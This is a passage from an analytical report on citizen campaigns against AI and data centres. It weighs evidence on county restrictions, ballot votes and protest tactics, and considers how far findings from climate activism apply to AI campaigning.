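There is little doubt about what the public contributed in the binding votes, because voters made the decision. It is much harder to show that public pressure stops construction elsewhere. Miklian compared projects whose county adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement with other projects. The last column of the table adjusts for announcement month and project size.

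| Projects | Number | Construction started | Adjusted difference from projects without an early restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early restriction | 788 | 47% | – |
| Early restriction, after opposition on record | 71 | 24% | −1 point |
| Early restriction, with no earlier opposition on record | 39 | 3% | −20 points |

The raw figures exaggerate the effect of restrictions, because developers announced 86 of the 110 restricted projects in 2026 and had little time to start building. For the two restricted groups combined, the adjusted difference was about 8 points fewer starts, with a plausible range from 17 points fewer to 2 points more. Developers cancelled 24 of the restricted projects, but the restriction clearly came first in only eight cases, and the cancellation came first in ten.

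Miklian had expected the largest gap where residents had organized before the vote, and found the opposite. Late organizing could explain this result even if protest doesn't help developers. Residents often organize only once a company applies for a permit, and by then a moratorium on new applications may not cover the project. Birmingham, Alabama, for example, paused applications for large data centres but let two projects already in the permit process continue. Some counties may also have thinner records, with both protests and the start of construction going unreported.

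Politicians seem to have noticed the opposition. Residents of Piqua, Ohio, voted to recall the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a data centre for Meta. Stanciuc reports that six weeks before the election, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits, and that he lost to a candidate who promised a moratorium. Fear of the voters plausibly explains the halt, though Abbott may have had other reasons.

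Most of this pressure was not about catastrophic risk. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists concerns about electricity costs, local control and the speed of building. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution, which Black environmental organizers had been fighting for years. The votes may therefore be due as much to established environmental groups as to new concern about AI. A developer that loses in one town can build in another, but this becomes harder as restrictions spread. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity.

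The 43 cases that Pi and colleagues examined cover a wider range of demands. British students, for instance, forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that had graded their A-levels, the exams that decide university places. Campaigns tended to do better when, as with the A-level grades, the harm was tangible and someone was clearly responsible for it. Success was often partial or reversible. The cases can't show how often public pressure works, because the researchers chose well-documented, high-impact ones, and campaigns that achieved nothing are less likely to be well documented.

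A law that restricts the most advanced AI systems would be a much bigger step than action on grading software or data centres. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and temporarily pause advanced AI development. The walkout took place seven weeks later, so it can't have led to the bill. Earlier campaigning may have contributed, but introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

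### Tasks that give one person a visible share

To strengthen participative efficacy, a campaign needs tasks whose results its members can see. Climate campaigns can, for example, ask people to use less energy at home. One person's savings change the climate very little, but they do cut emissions, and the person can see the drop in energy use on a meter.

AI has no obvious counterpart. Giving up chatbots is the closest, but 51% of US adults in the survey by Gottfried and colleagues already didn't use them, and few of those people can have felt they were slowing AI down. A coordinated boycott might put more pressure on companies, though each participant's contribution would be about as hard to see as a marcher's.

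Local hearings look more promising. A council has only a few members, and one well-informed resident can change what they discuss. Timing matters, because counties were most likely to adopt their first restriction in the six months after a developer announced a project. In 15 counties, Miklian found news reports announcing the date of an upcoming hearing or vote, typically 12 days ahead, and residents took part in 11 of the 15. In a town with no newspaper, residents may not hear about a hearing in time unless a volunteer reads the council's agendas and warns them.

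Miklian cites research finding that homeowners with time to attend hearings have disproportionate influence over decisions about land. A night-shift worker who rents a flat might get more from phoning a legislator, which takes five minutes. Staff usually keep a tally of such calls, but the caller rarely learns whether the call changed anything.

Small chapters can offer people jobs that would be missed if nobody did them. Rehman has handed out leaflets, organized media campaigns, given public talks and helped to organize an emergency protest. On its page, Irreplaceable mainly asks people to sign its demand and join the walkout. These requests suit a campaign that wants to recruit quickly, but someone who adds one signature to thousands has little reason to feel needed. Signing a petition could be the first step towards a local job, as long as someone phones the people who sign.

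Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to treat the implementation of a decision as a separate stage that needs continued pressure. After a victory, when members might otherwise drift away, this would give a chapter something to do, such as checking whether a developer keeps to its permit.

The table shows how well the evidence supports each recommendation. "Tested" means an experiment covering at least one AI issue measured what people did.

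| Recommendation | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Help people plan when, where and how to act | Tested, but only for signing petitions | British chatbot experiment on many issues, including facial recognition |
| Combine evidence of past success with the friendships people make by campaigning | Inferred from climate studies | American megastudy, mostly measuring commitments |
| Don't exaggerate the expected turnout | Inferred from climate studies | German experiment, using reported attendance |
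| Give each chapter member a job of their own | Inferred from climate studies | Surveys of intentions, and interviews |
| Send residents to hearings soon after a developer announces a data centre | Untested | Records of when counties adopted restrictions |
| Ask members to phone legislators | Untested | No study of AI campaigns |
| Give chapters the job of monitoring promises after a win | Untested | Advice based on 43 case studies |
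| Answer the race argument with the nuclear freeze | Untested | One campaign's reading of history |

Even the recommendation that has been tested is modest. Hackenburg and colleagues found that planning worked about as well as several other strategies, and a person can sign a petition without meeting another supporter.

### How far does the climate evidence apply?

Many of the climate studies surveyed young, left-leaning Europeans, but the opposition to data centres looks different. Of the 38 places with ballot questions that Miklian could match to presidential results, 29 had voted Republican in 2024. The climate findings may therefore be of little use in predicting what would bring people in these places back for a second meeting.

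The American megastudy is a partial exception, because its participants had an average age of 48 and lived across the United States. But most of its messages had little effect on Republicans. Republicans may respond less to messages about collective action on any issue, or they may just have already made up their minds about the climate. If the second explanation is right, similar messages about AI might work better on them.

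Most of the climate studies also measured intentions. In the pooled studies, efficacy predicted behaviour less well than it predicted intentions, so campaigners should expect a smaller effect on attendance than on survey answers. Hackenburg and colleagues go further and warn that results based on attitudes may generalize poorly to behaviour.

The result may be different for a small movement. One more person makes almost no difference to a march of 100,000 but adds about 4% to a rally of two dozen, so free-riding should be less of a problem for AI campaigns today than for the climate strikes. It is more likely that people will stay away because they expect nobody else to come, as Klandermans proposed. Learning that others were going discouraged people in Germany and Hong Kong, but it might encourage people to attend a small AI protest. An organizer could test this by telling a random half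 of a mailing list how many people have signed up.

Climate campaigners have also had decades to win victories and gain experienced members, and an AI campaign can't draw on all of that. Being new may help, though, because opinions about AI may be less settled than opinions about the climate. If so, evidence that a campaign has worked could have a larger effect, and so could evidence that it has failed.

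### Should campaigners build a mass constituency at all?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that policy follows public demand, at least when the public cares enough, and that elites and institutions decide issues that are a low priority for the public. Given the power of the technology lobby, they expect policy to favour the industry unless large numbers of people mobilize. Their historical examples include campaigns on civil rights, the climate and gun rights, and they cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable effect on policy since 1945.

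Concern alone has evidently not been enough. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in early 2026, 65% of US adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In a November exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Casar called the revolt against data centres "just the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake".

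But the historical evidence doesn't show that the constituency has to be large. Interest groups can be small, and the list of 300 leaves out the groups that failed. Trippenbach and colleagues also mention the cryptocurrency lobby's success in Washington, an odd example for their case because it shows that an organized minority with money can win without a mass movement.

Sceptics worry that mobilizing the public will make AI a partisan issue, as happened with climate change in the United States. In February, RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) observed that AI had not become one, "at least not yet". By November, this showed signs of changing among politicians. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) notes that data centres featured in Texas Democrats' platforms "all the way down the ballot", and Democrats who opposed the build-out won the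 governor's races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

Voters had not divided in the same way. Republican-leaning places rejected data centres as consistently as Democratic ones, and Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party handles AI better. In the seven-country survey, political ideology didn't predict support for regulation. But voters often follow their party's leaders, so they could still divide if one party makes AI its cause. A campaign might reduce that risk by recruiting Republican officials early, though this is untested.

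Another objection is that a mass movement will make crude demands. A moratorium on data centres, for instance, also blocks ordinary computing, and does not stop a company from training a dangerous model elsewhere. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* criticises the vagueness of anti-AI protest, but adds that this ambiguity is "mirrored and reinforced at the regulatory level". Experts and officials are not necessarily clearer than marchers about what they want to restrict. A movement can also leave the details to specialists, as long as its members can tell whether the resulting law is what they asked for.

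The risk of losing access is harder to judge. Specialists who privately advise ministers or companies may fear being shut out if people associate them with protesters. The experiments on radical groups measured how the public rates moderate organizations, not whether officials keep meeting them. One organization could march while another advises, but officials may not see them as separate if they share staff or donors. Access is worth protecting only if it changes decisions, which is as hard to show for a private meeting as for a march.
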